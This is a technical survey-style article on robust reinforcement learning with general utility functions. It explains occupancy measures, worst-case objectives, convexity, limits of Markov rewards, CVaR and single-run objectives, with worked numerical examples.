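# Robust reinforcement learning with general utility functionals

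## Background: expected return, occupancy measures and worst-case objectives

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error, normally to maximize the total reward it collects over time. Its designers must specify the reward in advance, and they may specify the wrong one. Robust reinforcement learning guards against this error, and against errors about the environment, by training the agent for a set of possible rewards or environments and scoring it on the worst of them.

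Most of this work measures success by expected total reward. Some goals instead concern how often things happen, such as visiting every part of a building about equally often or sending a fixed share of traffic down one road. A *general utility* can score these goals because its input is how often the agent takes each action in each state. Robust reinforcement learning with general utilities seeks a policy that still performs acceptably when the utility or the environment differs from the one assumed in training.

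### Markov decision processes and occupancy measures

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution $\rho(s)$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ and a reward $r(s,a)$. At each step the agent observes the state, takes an action, receives the reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

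A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value. The expected return is the average of the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$ over all random outcomes. When the model is known, some policy that looks only at the current state and never randomises has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's, including policies that depend on the whole history. Grand-Clément (2026) proves this classical result in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

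The central object in what follows is the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair:

$$\lambda(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The weights $\gamma^t$ sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor in front makes the shares sum to one. Many authors omit that factor, which makes their occupancies larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. This affects comparisons of constants between papers but not the concepts. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the formula as an average over time, with the time step drawn from a geometric distribution. If the process stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step, $\lambda(s,a)$ is the probability that it stops on that pair.

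Not every set of shares is achievable. An agent can't spend half its time in a room that it has no way of entering. The flow equation captures this restriction, one line for each state $s$:

$$\sum_a \lambda(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\lambda(s',a').$$

The left side is the share of time spent in $s$. The first term on the right counts the runs that start in $s$. The second counts transitions into $s$, with an extra $\gamma$ because the agent arrives one step after it departs. The non-negative solutions of these equations are exactly the occupancy measures that some policy can produce. That policy is $\pi(a \mid s) = \lambda(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \lambda(s,a')$ in every state the agent reaches, and can be chosen arbitrarily in the others.

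One of Grand-Clément's small examples shows how to compute an occupancy measure. It has a start state, a good state and a bad state. In the simplest version, action 1 in the start state leads to the good state, action 2 leads to the bad state, and both lead straight back to the start. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the policy picks action 1 with probability 0.75. The agent is in the start state at every even step, so the occupancy of that state is $0.1 \times (1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots) = 1/1.9 \approx 0.526$. The occupancy of the good state is then $0.9 \times 0.75 \times 0.526 \approx 0.355$, and that of the bad state is about 0.118. These values satisfy the flow equation for the start state, since $0.1 + 0.9 \times (0.355 + 0.118) \approx 0.526$.

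### Why expected return is linear

To compute the expected return, one can add up rewards step by step along a trajectory. One can also collect all visits to the same pair first and multiply by that pair's reward once:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a) \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\langle r, \lambda\rangle.$$

Here $\langle r,\lambda\rangle$ is the inner product $\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\lambda(s,a)$. If the reward is 1 in the example's good state and 0 in the others, the return is $0.355/0.1 = 3.55$.

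Expected return is therefore a linear function of the occupancy measure. Each visit to a state-action pair earns a fixed reward, regardless of how the agent spends the rest of its time. Apart from discounting, the agent's hundredth visit to the same corner of a warehouse earns as much as its first. This suits many tasks but not exploration, where each additional visit is worth less than the one before.

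### General utilities and the worst case

A general utility is any function $f(\lambda)$ of the occupancy measure, linear or not. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) sets out the framework for utilities that are concave in $\lambda$, with expected return as the linear special case. Its examples include a reward minus a penalty that grows as a policy approaches or exceeds a cost limit, and the entropy of the state shares, which is largest when the agent spreads its time evenly. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) includes the squared distance between the agent's occupancy and an expert's. Some of these are maximised and others minimised, but a change of sign converts one into the other, so from here on $f$ is a cost to minimise. Expected return becomes $f(\lambda)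 = -\langle r,\lambda\rangle$, up to the constant factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Now suppose that the designers don't know the cost exactly. Write $f_\xi$ for the cost when the unknown parameter takes the value $\xi$, and let the uncertainty set $\Xi$ contain every value that they want to guard against. Usually $\Xi$ surrounds a nominal value, the one that ordinary training would assume. The robust problem is

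$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\xi \in \Xi}\ f_\xi(\lambda^\pi),$$

where $\lambda^\pi$ is the occupancy measure of policy $\pi$. The order of the two operations matters. The designers commit to a policy first, and the worst $\xi$ for that particular policy then determines its score. Holding the policy fixed and taking only the inner maximum gives the worst-case objective, $\Gamma(\pi) = \max_{\xi \in \Xi} f_\xi(\lambda^\pi)$, which Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, call the robust envelope. If the uncertainty lies in the transition probabilities instead, the formula keeps its outline, but $\xi$ now acts on the occupancy measure: the same policy spends its time differently in a different environment.

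The literature has a gap between reward-robust methods, which mostly keep expected return as the objective and let only the reward vary, and general-utility methods, which mostly allow a nonlinear objective but assume that it is known and correct. The two main attempts to close it address different kinds of error. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Utility*, train against uncertain dynamics, while Liu and colleagues train against an uncertain utility.

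### The target-share example

A problem with one state and two actions is enough to show what the minimum and the maximum do. The policy picks action 1 with probability $p$, so the occupancy measure is $(p, 1-p)$ for any discount factor. The agent should pick action 1 a certain share of the time, as a dispatcher might have to send a certain share of jobs to one depot. If the right share is $\xi$, the policy's loss is $(p-\xi)^2$.

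The designers believe that the target is 0.8. They allow that the true value may lie anywhere in $[0.5, 0.9]$, so there is more room for error below the nominal value than above it. For a fixed $p$, the cost grows with the distance between $p$ and $\xi$, so the worst target is always the end of the interval that lies further away. This means that checking the two ends is sufficient:

$$\Gamma(p) = \max\{(p-0.5)^2,\ (p-0.9)^2\}.$$

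| Policy | Cost if target is 0.5 | Cost if target is 0.8 | Cost if target is 0.9 | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, p = 0.8 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Robust, p = 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Always action 1, p = 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Never action 1, p = 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The worst-case cost is lowest at the midpoint of the interval, $p = 0.7$, where both ends are 0.2 away and the cost is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. This is less than half the worst-case cost of the nominal policy. The solution depends only on the ends of the interval, not on the nominal target.

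However, the robust policy does worse if the designers were right that the target is 0.8. Its loss is then 0.01, while the nominal policy's is zero. More generally, the robust policy has the lower loss only when the true target is below 0.75, halfway between 0.7 and 0.8. Anyone who is confident that the target is at least 0.75 is better off keeping the nominal policy or shrinking the uncertainty set.

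The last two rows show the deterministic policies, included because some deterministic policy is always optimal for a known expected return. Here the better one, $p = 1$, has a worst cost of 0.25, more than six times that of the robust policy.

### Convexity and stationary points

Whether a training method can find the best policy depends largely on the shape of the objective. A function of one variable is convex if its slope never decreases, which for a smooth function means that its second derivative is never negative. A function of several variables is convex if it is convex along every straight line. The value of a convex function at the midpoint of two points is therefore at most the average of its values at those points. A function is concave if its negative is convex, and linear functions are both convex and concave.

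A stationary point is a point where no small permitted step improves the objective to first order. If the problem is smooth and the point is inside the permitted region, the gradient there is zero. For a convex cost on a convex region, every stationary point is a global minimum, so a method that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck at a worse point. Without convexity, a stationary point may not be a global minimum.

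The definition also covers points where $\Gamma$ has a corner. In the target-share example, $\Gamma$ has slope $-0.4$ just to the left of $p = 0.7$ and $+0.4$ just to the right. It has no derivative at $0.7$, but a step in either direction increases $\Gamma$, so the point is stationary.

The robust problem has two variables, and the shape of $f_\xi(\lambda)$ matters in each. Convexity in $\lambda$ matters for choosing the policy, and concavity in $\xi$ matters for finding the worst case. The squared cost $(p-\xi)^2$ has second derivative 2 in each variable, so it is convex in both $\lambda$ and $\xi$, and not concave in $\xi$. The phrase "concave utility" can mislead here because Zhang and colleagues use it for a quantity to be maximised that is concave in $\lambda$, while Liu and colleagues use it for a cost that is concave in $\xi$.

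With the dynamics fixed, taking the worst case preserves convexity. If every $f_\xi$ is convex in $\lambda$, so is their maximum. The achievable occupancy measures are the solutions of a system of linear equations and inequalities, so they form a convex set. A designer who knows the dynamics and can optimise over $\lambda$ directly therefore has a convex problem.

Most methods adjust the policy rather than $\lambda$, and a problem that is convex in $\lambda$ may not be convex in the policy. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) prove this for entropy in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, using a process with six states. The agent starts in one state, moves left or right, and ends in one of three final states, E1, E2 or E3. The left branch leads to E1 or E2, and the right branch leads to E2 or E3. The numbers below are one choice that shows the loss of convexity. If $\gamma$ is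 close to 1 and the agent stays in the final state it reaches, it spends nearly all its time there.

| Policy | Go left at start | From left, go to E1 | From right, go to E2 | Shares of E1, E2, E3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Average of A's and B's probabilities | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8, 1/4, 3/8 |
| Toss a coin, then follow A or B throughout | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

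Policies A and B both distribute probability evenly over the final states, with entropy $\log 3 \approx 1.099$. The policy halfway between them has entropy of about 1.082. Negative entropy, treated as a cost, is therefore higher at the midpoint than at either end, so it is not convex in the policy. This happens because the probability of reaching a final state is a product of two choice probabilities, and the product of averaged factors generally differs from the average of the products.

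If the agent tosses a coin at the start to choose between A and B and follows that policy from then on, its occupancy measure is the exact average of theirs. The last row gives the probabilities for the state-by-state policy with the same occupancy measure, which the division rule recovers. That rule weights each policy's choices by how often the policy reaches the branch. B goes left twice as often as A, so B's choice on the left counts double.

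Products can also create stationary points that are far from optimal, even with a linear cost. Suppose an agent must choose "forward" in two consecutive rooms to reach a goal, where it then stays, and any other choice leads to a dead end. If it goes forward with probabilities $x$ and $y$, the goal's share of time is $\gamma^2 xy$. The worst possible policy, $x = y = 0$, is a stationary point because both partial derivatives are zero there. Going forward more often in one room doesn't help if the agent always fails in the other.

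The trouble goes away if the agent sometimes starts in the second room. Going forward there then helps immediately, and after that going forward in the first room helps too. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a known utility that is concave in $\lambda$. If the policy is a table of probabilities and every state has some chance of being the starting state, every stationary point is a global optimum, although the problem is not convex in the policy. This is an example of what Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, call hidden convexity, where an invertible change of variables turns a nonconvex problem into a convex one.

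Neural network parameters determine the action probabilities through a nonlinear function, which can also destroy convexity. Even the target-share cost with a known target of 0.8 stops being convex if a single parameter $\theta$ sets $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The cost is 0.64 at $\theta = -8$ and 0.09 at $\theta = 0$, an average of about 0.36, but it is 0.61 at the midpoint $\theta = -4$. Milosevic and Scherf argue that this removes much of the reason for staying with expected return. Deep reinforcement learning already relies on local improvement, so in their view a nonlinear utility doesn't fundamentally change the problem, as long as the utility is differentiable in the occupancy measure. This argument is persuasive for a known utility, but it doesn't automatically extend to a worst-case objective, which can fail to be differentiable at exactly the policy the designers want, as $\Gamma$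 does at $p = 0.7$.

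## Choosing the objective: when expected return is not enough

The target-share task needs a nonlinear cost. Many tasks don't, and giving up expected return is a serious drawback because most standard algorithms rely on it. To tell the two kinds of task apart, it helps to compare two policies, A and B, with a third that tosses a fair coin at the start of each run and then follows A or B to the end. Under expected return, the third policy's score is always the average of the other two. Suppose the task is to pick action 1 half the time, and A always picks it while B never does. A and B both fail, but the third policy has the right share on average. Designers who rank the third policy above both A and B can't express that ranking with expected return.

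Other designers would call the third policy a failure too, because in each run it picks action 1 either every time or never. They need an objective that scores each run separately. The choice of objective therefore depends on whether a visit has a fixed value and whether only the average over runs matters.

| | Only the average over runs matters | Individual runs matter |
|---|---|---|
| Each visit has a fixed value | Expected return, $\langle r,\lambda\rangle$ | Functional of the return distribution, such as CVaR |
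| A visit's value depends on the other visits | General utility, $f(\lambda)$ | Single-run utility, $\mathbb{E}[f(\hat\lambda)]$ |

Here $\hat\lambda$ is the share of time the agent spends on each state-action pair in a single run. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result over the worst runs, which make up a chosen fraction of all runs.

### Four nonlinear objectives

For exploration, the usual cost is negative entropy. Write $\mu(s)=\sum_a \lambda(s,a)$ for the share of time in state $s$. The cost is

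$$f(\lambda)=\sum_s \mu(s)\log\mu(s),$$

which is lowest when all the shares are equal. A fixed reward can't replace it. If one room pays more than the others, the agent spends as much time there as it can. If all rooms pay the same, every policy earns the same, including one that never leaves the first room. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, apply the formula to state-action pairs instead of states. Their version also pushes the agent to try all actions equally often, which is a different task if some actions are useless or harmful.

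For imitation, Zhang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the expert's state shares $\mu_E$:

$$f(\lambda)=\sum_s \mu(s)\log\frac{\mu(s)}{\mu_E(s)}.$$

The divergence between the agent's and the expert's shares of time in each state is zero only when the shares match. A reward based on the expert's shares does not ensure a match. Suppose an expert spends 1/3 of the time in state 1 and 2/3 in state 2, and the designers reward each state by the expert's share. An agent that copies the expert earns $1/9+4/9=5/9$ per step, but one that stays in state 2 earns 6/9, so training favours staying in the expert's most frequent state. KL divergence is infinite if the agent enters a state that the expert never visits, while squared distance penalises a brief visit only slightly. Both are Bregman divergences, which *Efficient Model-Based Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning through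 Greedy Mirror Descent* (Moreno, Brégère and colleagues, 2024) allows as imitation losses. Designers who partly trust a reward can combine it with imitation. *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) does this by maximising the reward minus a constant times the KL divergence from the expert.

In large environments it may be more useful to cover a few features, such as position and speed, than to visit every state. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the feature vector of a pair. Zhang and colleagues maximise the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix (computed without subtracting the mean), so the cost is

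$$f(\lambda)=-\sigma_{\min}\Big(\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)\phi(s,a)^\top\Big)=-\min_{\|v\|=1}\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\,\big(v^\top\phi(s,a)\big)^2.$$

In the second form, $(v^\top\phi)^2$ is an ordinary reward for covering direction $v$ in feature space, and the objective uses the direction the agent has covered least. If the agent spends a share $p$ of its time on feature vector $(1,0)$ and the rest on $(0,1)$, the eigenvalues are $p$ and $1-p$, and the smaller one is largest at $p=1/2$. With a fixed reward for the first direction, the agent chooses $p=1$, and the smaller eigenvalue is zero.

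The fourth objective applies when several groups or goals each have their own reward. A concave welfare function $g$ combines the totals:

$$f(\lambda)=-g\big(\langle r_1,\lambda\rangle,\dots,\langle r_k,\lambda\rangle\big).$$

Suppose a clinic's scheduler gives a share $p$ of its time to one group of patients and $1-p$ to another. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted sum $0.6p+0.4(1-p)$ is largest at $p=1$, so the second group gets no time. The weighted sum of logarithms, $0.6\log p+0.4\log(1-p)$, is largest at $p=0.6$. Designers who would rather state an acceptable range than a trade-off can minimize the squared distance between the vector of total rewards and a convex target set, a formula given in *On the Convergence and Sample Efficiency of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient Method* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2021). With only one reward, applying an increasing function $g$ to the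 expected return does not change how policies are ranked.

A cap on an expected cost can also require more than one fixed reward, because it amounts to a min-max problem in which an opponent chooses the penalty for exceeding the cap.

### What a Markov reward can express

These failures all occur because a fixed reward can't make a randomised policy better than every deterministic one. Expected return is a linear function of the occupancy measure, and the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided convex set with deterministic policies at its corners. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, so some deterministic policy always maximises expected return.

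Knowing the optimum in advance doesn't help us choose a reward that singles it out. The natural candidate is the negative slope of the cost at the optimum. For the cost $(p-0.8)^2$, that slope is zero at $p=0.8$, so the reward is zero everywhere and all policies tie. All policies also tie with entropy when all states have equal shares, because the slope $\log\mu(s)+1$ is then the same in every state.

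Some tasks cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state and action, even if the agent never randomises. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) shows this for each of three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories. It also gives efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or report that none exists.

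A small case shows why. An agent alternates between rooms X and Y whatever it does, and in each room it can choose action 1 or action 2. The designers accept any deterministic policy that uses the same action in both rooms. Let $R(i,j)$ be the return from action $i$ in X and action $j$ in Y. Each room contributes separately, so

$$R(1,1)+R(2,2)=R(1,2)+R(2,1).$$

The two acceptable policies can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones, because the two pairs' scores must have the same sum. A general utility can separate them. If $p_X$ and $p_Y$ are the probabilities of action 1 in the two rooms, the cost $(p_X-p_Y)^2$ is zero for both acceptable policies and one for the others. Since the agent's time in each room is fixed, the cost is also convex in $\lambda$.

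However, a policy that tosses a fair coin at every step has $p_X=p_Y=1/2$ and also incurs no penalty, although its actions in the two rooms differ half the time. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) explain that, in general, utilities of the average occupancy can express more orderings of policies than a fixed reward can, but are poor at ordering trajectories. Utilities of the occupancy in individual runs are better at ordering trajectories but worse at ordering policies.

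### Why Bellman's equation fails

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rest on Bellman's equation,

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big],$$

where $V(s)$ is the best expected return from state $s$ onwards. The equation lets an algorithm solve each state separately, given the values of the states that follow. This works because rewards add up: what the agent earned earlier, or would have earned on another branch, has no effect on the best choice now.

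With a nonlinear $f$, the best action in one branch can depend on what happens in the others. In Hazan and colleagues' six-state process, the left branch leads to E1 or E2 and the right branch to E2 or E3. Suppose the agent goes left half the time and wants to maximise the entropy of the final states. If the left branch always ends in E1, the best policy on the right splits its runs evenly between E2 and E3. If the left branch always ends in E2, the best policy on the right always chooses E3. An agent on the right faces the same future in both cases, but its best action depends on what happens in runs that went left, which a recursion over future states does not take into account.

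Zhang and colleagues conclude that general utilities have no well-defined value function, so methods that learn one, such as Q-learning, don't apply directly. One alternative is to follow the gradient of $f(\lambda)$ with respect to the policy. Another is to work in rounds and make Bellman's equation hold within each round. Moreno and colleagues do this by replacing the cost with its tangent at the current policy's occupancy. Because the tangent is linear, its negative slope serves as an ordinary reward for that round, and dynamic programming can find the next policy.

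The method also penalises large changes to the policy, because without a penalty the agent can oscillate forever. In the target-share example, the cost $(p-0.8)^2$ has slope 0.4 at $p=1$, so the temporary reward for action 1 is $-0.4$, and an agent that maximises it jumps to $p=0$. The slope there is $-1.6$, so the reward becomes 1.6 and the agent jumps back to $p=1$. Moreno and colleagues prove that with the penalty, known dynamics and a convex cost whose slopes are bounded, the best policy found in $K$ rounds is within a constant times $1/\sqrt{K}$ of the optimum.

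### When the spread of returns matters

Another alternative to maximising expected return keeps the reward fixed but uses an objective that depends on more of the distribution of the return $G$ over runs than its mean. Designers can maximise an expected utility $\mathbb{E}[u(G)]$, where a concave $u$ makes losses count for more than equal gains. They can also maximise the CVaR at level $\alpha$, the mean return in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs.

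If policies may use memory, these objectives cannot be written as functions of $\lambda$. Consider one state in which action 1 gives reward 1 and action 2 gives reward 0, with $\gamma=0.9$. The "commit" policy tosses a fair coin once and repeats the chosen action forever. The "alternate" policy tosses a fair coin for its first action and then switches at every step. Both pick action 1 with probability 1/2 at each step, so both have $\lambda=(1/2,1/2)$, but their return distributions differ. The commit policy's return is $1/(1-0.9)=10$ if it chooses action 1 and 0 if it chooses action 2. The alternate policy's return is $1/(1-0.81)\approx5.26$ if it starts with action 1 and $0.9/(1-0.81)\approx4.74$ if it starts with action 2.

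| Policy | Occupancy | Possible returns, equally likely | Expected return | CVaR at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | (1/2, 1/2) | 10 or 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Alternate | (1/2, 1/2) | 5.26 or 4.74 | 5 | 4.74 |

Every $f(\lambda)$ gives the two policies the same score, and so does the worst case over any set of such functions. The restriction to policies with memory is necessary because, if a policy looks only at the current state, its occupancy measure $\lambda$ determines how it acts in every state it visits. In a known environment, $\lambda$ therefore also determines its return distribution. But policies that ignore the past are often not optimal for CVaR.

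CVaR is closely related to robustness. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone (2015) proved that the CVaR of a total cost equals the worst expected cost that an adversary can cause by altering the transition probabilities. Along any trajectory, the product of the factors by which the adversary multiplies these probabilities can be at most $1/\alpha$.

Suppose a delivery has two legs, each of which fails independently with probability 0.2, and the cost $C$ is the number of failures. Both legs fail in 4% of runs and exactly one fails in 32%. The worst 20% of runs therefore consists of the 4% with two failures and another 16% with one, so the CVaR is $(0.04\times2+0.16\times1)/0.2=1.2$. The adversary's budget is $1/0.2=5$. It can use the whole budget on the first leg, raising that leg's failure probability from 0.2 to 1. The second leg's failure probability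 stays at 0.2, so the expected number of failures is also 1.2.

If the adversary could multiply each leg's failure probability by five independently, both legs would always fail and the cost would be 2. Many robust methods allow this by assuming a rectangular uncertainty set, in which the probabilities at different states vary independently, so they can be far more pessimistic than CVaR. But CVaR only protects against errors in the dynamics, because if the designers chose the wrong reward, it averages over the wrong tail of outcomes.

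To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues added the remaining budget to the state and wrote a Bellman-style recursion. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik, 2023) showed that this recursion can return a suboptimal policy, however finely the algorithm divides the budget. At each step, the adversary distributes its budget over the possible next states, and the recursion lets the agent choose the best action for the budget in each. But in the actual problem, the agent must commit to its policy before the adversary moves. The recursion is still valid for evaluating a fixed policy.

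A safer method uses another formula for the CVaR of a cost $C$, $\min_b\{b+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[\max(C-b,0)]\}$. In the delivery example, $b=1$ gives $1+5\times0.04=1.2$, as before. For a fixed $b$, the expression being minimized is an expected utility, so ordinary dynamic programming works once the state includes the running total cost. An outer search then finds the best $b$.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Pires et al., 2025) generalises this idea. Its algorithms add a rescaled running total of past rewards to the state and compute the full distribution of future returns, not only its mean. The method can optimise CVaR and handle tasks such as keeping an accumulated quantity near a set point, though the paper shows that it cannot optimise some functionals. It also handles the target-share task scored run by run. If action 1 gives a reward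 of $1-\gamma$ and action 2 gives zero, the return equals the share of action 1 in that run.

### The single-run objection

The occupancy measure describes an average over infinitely many runs, but a deployed agent may have only one. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) gives the example of an agent that starts between two rooms with just enough steps to explore both. The best policy that depends only on the current state chooses either room with equal probability whenever the agent is in the middle. This explores the rooms evenly on average, but in half of all runs the agent explores the same room twice. An agent that remembered which room it explored first could always go to the other one next.

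Averaging the single-run occupancy $\hat\lambda$ over runs gives $\lambda$. For a convex cost, Jensen's inequality then implies

$$f(\lambda)=f\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\lambda]\big)\le\mathbb{E}\big[f(\hat\lambda)\big].$$

The two sides are equal if $f$ is linear, so the problem doesn't arise for expected return. For other convex costs, the usual objective underestimates the average cost of individual runs, and the policy that minimises this objective may not be the best one for a single run.

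The target-share example shows how much this can matter. If the agent picks action 1 independently with probability $p$ at each step, its expected single-run cost is $(p-\xi)^2$ plus the variance of its share in one run:

$$(1-\gamma)^2\sum_t\gamma^{2t}\,p(1-p)=\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,p(1-p).$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=0.7$, the variance is about 0.011, which raises the worst-case cost from 0.040 to 0.051. The best worst-case choice of $p$ is still 0.7, because the variance term has a slope of only $-0.02$ there. That is too small to move the minimum, where the slope of the original cost jumps from $-0.4$ to $+0.4$.

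An agent with memory can remove the extra cost entirely. The steps have weights 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. The agent takes action 1 whenever adding the next weight would keep that action's total at or below 0.7. Each weight is smaller than the sum of all later ones, so the total converges to exactly 0.7 in every run. This schedule meets the objective, but a dispatcher might not accept it because it begins with eleven picks of action 1 in a row.

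*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* bounds the loss from optimising for the average occupancy when the agent will have only $n$ runs. With high probability, the loss is at most proportional to $LT\sqrt{S/n}$, where $T$ is the length of a run, $S$ is the number of states and $L$ limits how fast the utility changes. The bound is very loose. For a problem the size of the paper's exploration experiment, with three states and six steps, the full formula gives about $146L$ for a single run at 95% confidence, but no two occupancies can differ in utility by more than $2L$. The formula gives a value below $2L$ only after about 5,300 runs.

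Mutti and colleagues compared the best single-run policy with the best average-occupancy policy on exploration, imitation and CVaR tasks, over 1,000 runs each. In the exploration and imitation tasks, the single-run policy achieved a perfect result every time, while the other policy sometimes did worse. The environments were deliberately tiny, so the results show that the gap exists but not how large it is in realistic tasks.

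Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) showed in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* that, with discounting, the gap generally persists even when runs are infinitely long, contrary to what the paper discussed above suggested. At $\gamma=0.9$, the first ten steps carry 65% of the total weight even in an infinitely long run, so lengthening the run doesn't average out early chance events. For strongly convex costs, they proved that the gap over $K$ runs is at least a constant times the variance of $\hat\lambda$, divided by $K$. In the target-share example, the gap is exactly $0.011/K$.

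The suggestion holds for undiscounted long-run averages if every policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. It fails if a run can get stuck in one of several places. For example, an agent that enters one of two rooms with equal probability and can never leave splits its time equally between them on average across runs, but in each run it sees only one room. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) repeats the claim that the distinction diminishes over an infinite horizon but omits these conditions.

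Optimising the single-run objective requires memory but not randomness. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials*, prove that some deterministic policy that uses the full history is always optimal for a single run of fixed length. Randomness can help when several copies of the agent run in parallel without communicating, because copies that follow the same deterministic policy in a deterministic environment all visit the same states.

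*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) recasts the task as an ordinary decision process by adding the occupancy accumulated so far to the state and applying the cost $f(\hat\lambda)$ once, at the end of a truncated run. Bellman's equation then holds again. This allows a fair defence of expected return, because the limits on Markov rewards depend on what counts as the state, and a single-run utility is an expected return once the state includes enough memory. Designers who are unsure of $f$ therefore have an ordinary problem with an uncertain reward on this larger state space.

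However, that space can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Santos and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even for smooth convex costs. They encode the subset-sum problem as a task in which the agent decides at each step whether to include a number, and the cost is the squared distance between the total and a target.

In practice, the method plans only from the agent's current situation, using a tree search that simulates possible futures 4,000 times before each action. Over ten runs per setting, the search had a lower single-run cost than the best average-occupancy policy in eight of nine comparisons and tied in the other. On exploration, the cost fell from 0.48 to 0.40 in FrozenLake, a small grid world, and from 0.70 to 0.61 in a discretised version of the MountainCar driving task. The method requires a simulator and a stored occupancy for every state-action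 pair, which limits it to fairly small problems.

A policy with low expected single-run cost can still do disastrously on rare runs. Santos and colleagues' 2026 paper therefore replaces the expectation with the entropic risk measure, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta f(\hat\lambda)}]$, which approaches the ordinary average as $\beta$ goes to zero and gives more weight to bad runs as $\beta$ grows. In the paper's example, a robot should explore three rooms evenly but may break down on the way to the third. The better policy tries to reach the third room when $\beta$ is small and alternates between the two safe rooms when $\beta$ is large.

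In some applications, the average is the objective. Moreno and colleagues give the example of charging many electric cars so that their average consumption, rather than each car's, follows an energy production target. If the cars behave independently, $\lambda$ describes the fleet well, and the description becomes more accurate as the fleet grows. The average can also be the objective in exploration if the designers pool the data from many episodes before using them.

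The other, practical reply is that with known dynamics and a convex cost, optimising over $\lambda$ is a convex problem, while the single-run version is NP-hard. For a fixed utility, most theory still addresses the average. For example, *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives guarantees for the occupancy of a mixture of policies. A deployed agent that draws one policy from such a mixture and keeps it for the whole run behaves like the coin-tossing policy that picks action 1 always or never, so its average can be perfect even if every run fails.

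## Existing methods for uncertain rewards under expected return

Reward-robust methods start from an uncertainty set $\mathcal R$ of possible rewards. An algorithm then finds the reward in $\mathcal R$ that gives the current policy its lowest return, changes the policy to do better under that reward, and repeats these two steps. The problem it tries to solve is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R\in\mathcal R}\ \langle R,\lambda^\pi\rangle .$$

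Higher values are better in this section. All returns are per step, meaning the expected return multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which puts them on the same scale as the rewards.

### Finding a policy for a set of rewards

With known dynamics, the worst reward for a fixed policy is usually easy to find because the return is linear in the reward. Improving the policy takes more care, because an algorithm that fully optimises against each worst case may never converge. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and the rewards for actions 1 and 2 are either (1, 0) or (0, 1). If the policy always picks action 1, the worst rewards are (0, 1), and the best response is to always pick action 2. The worst rewards are then (1, 0), so the algorithm alternates between the two actions forever. Grand-Clément uses this example to show that a reward-robust policy may have to randomise. Picking each action half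 the time guarantees a return of 0.5, while each deterministic policy has a worst-case return of 0.

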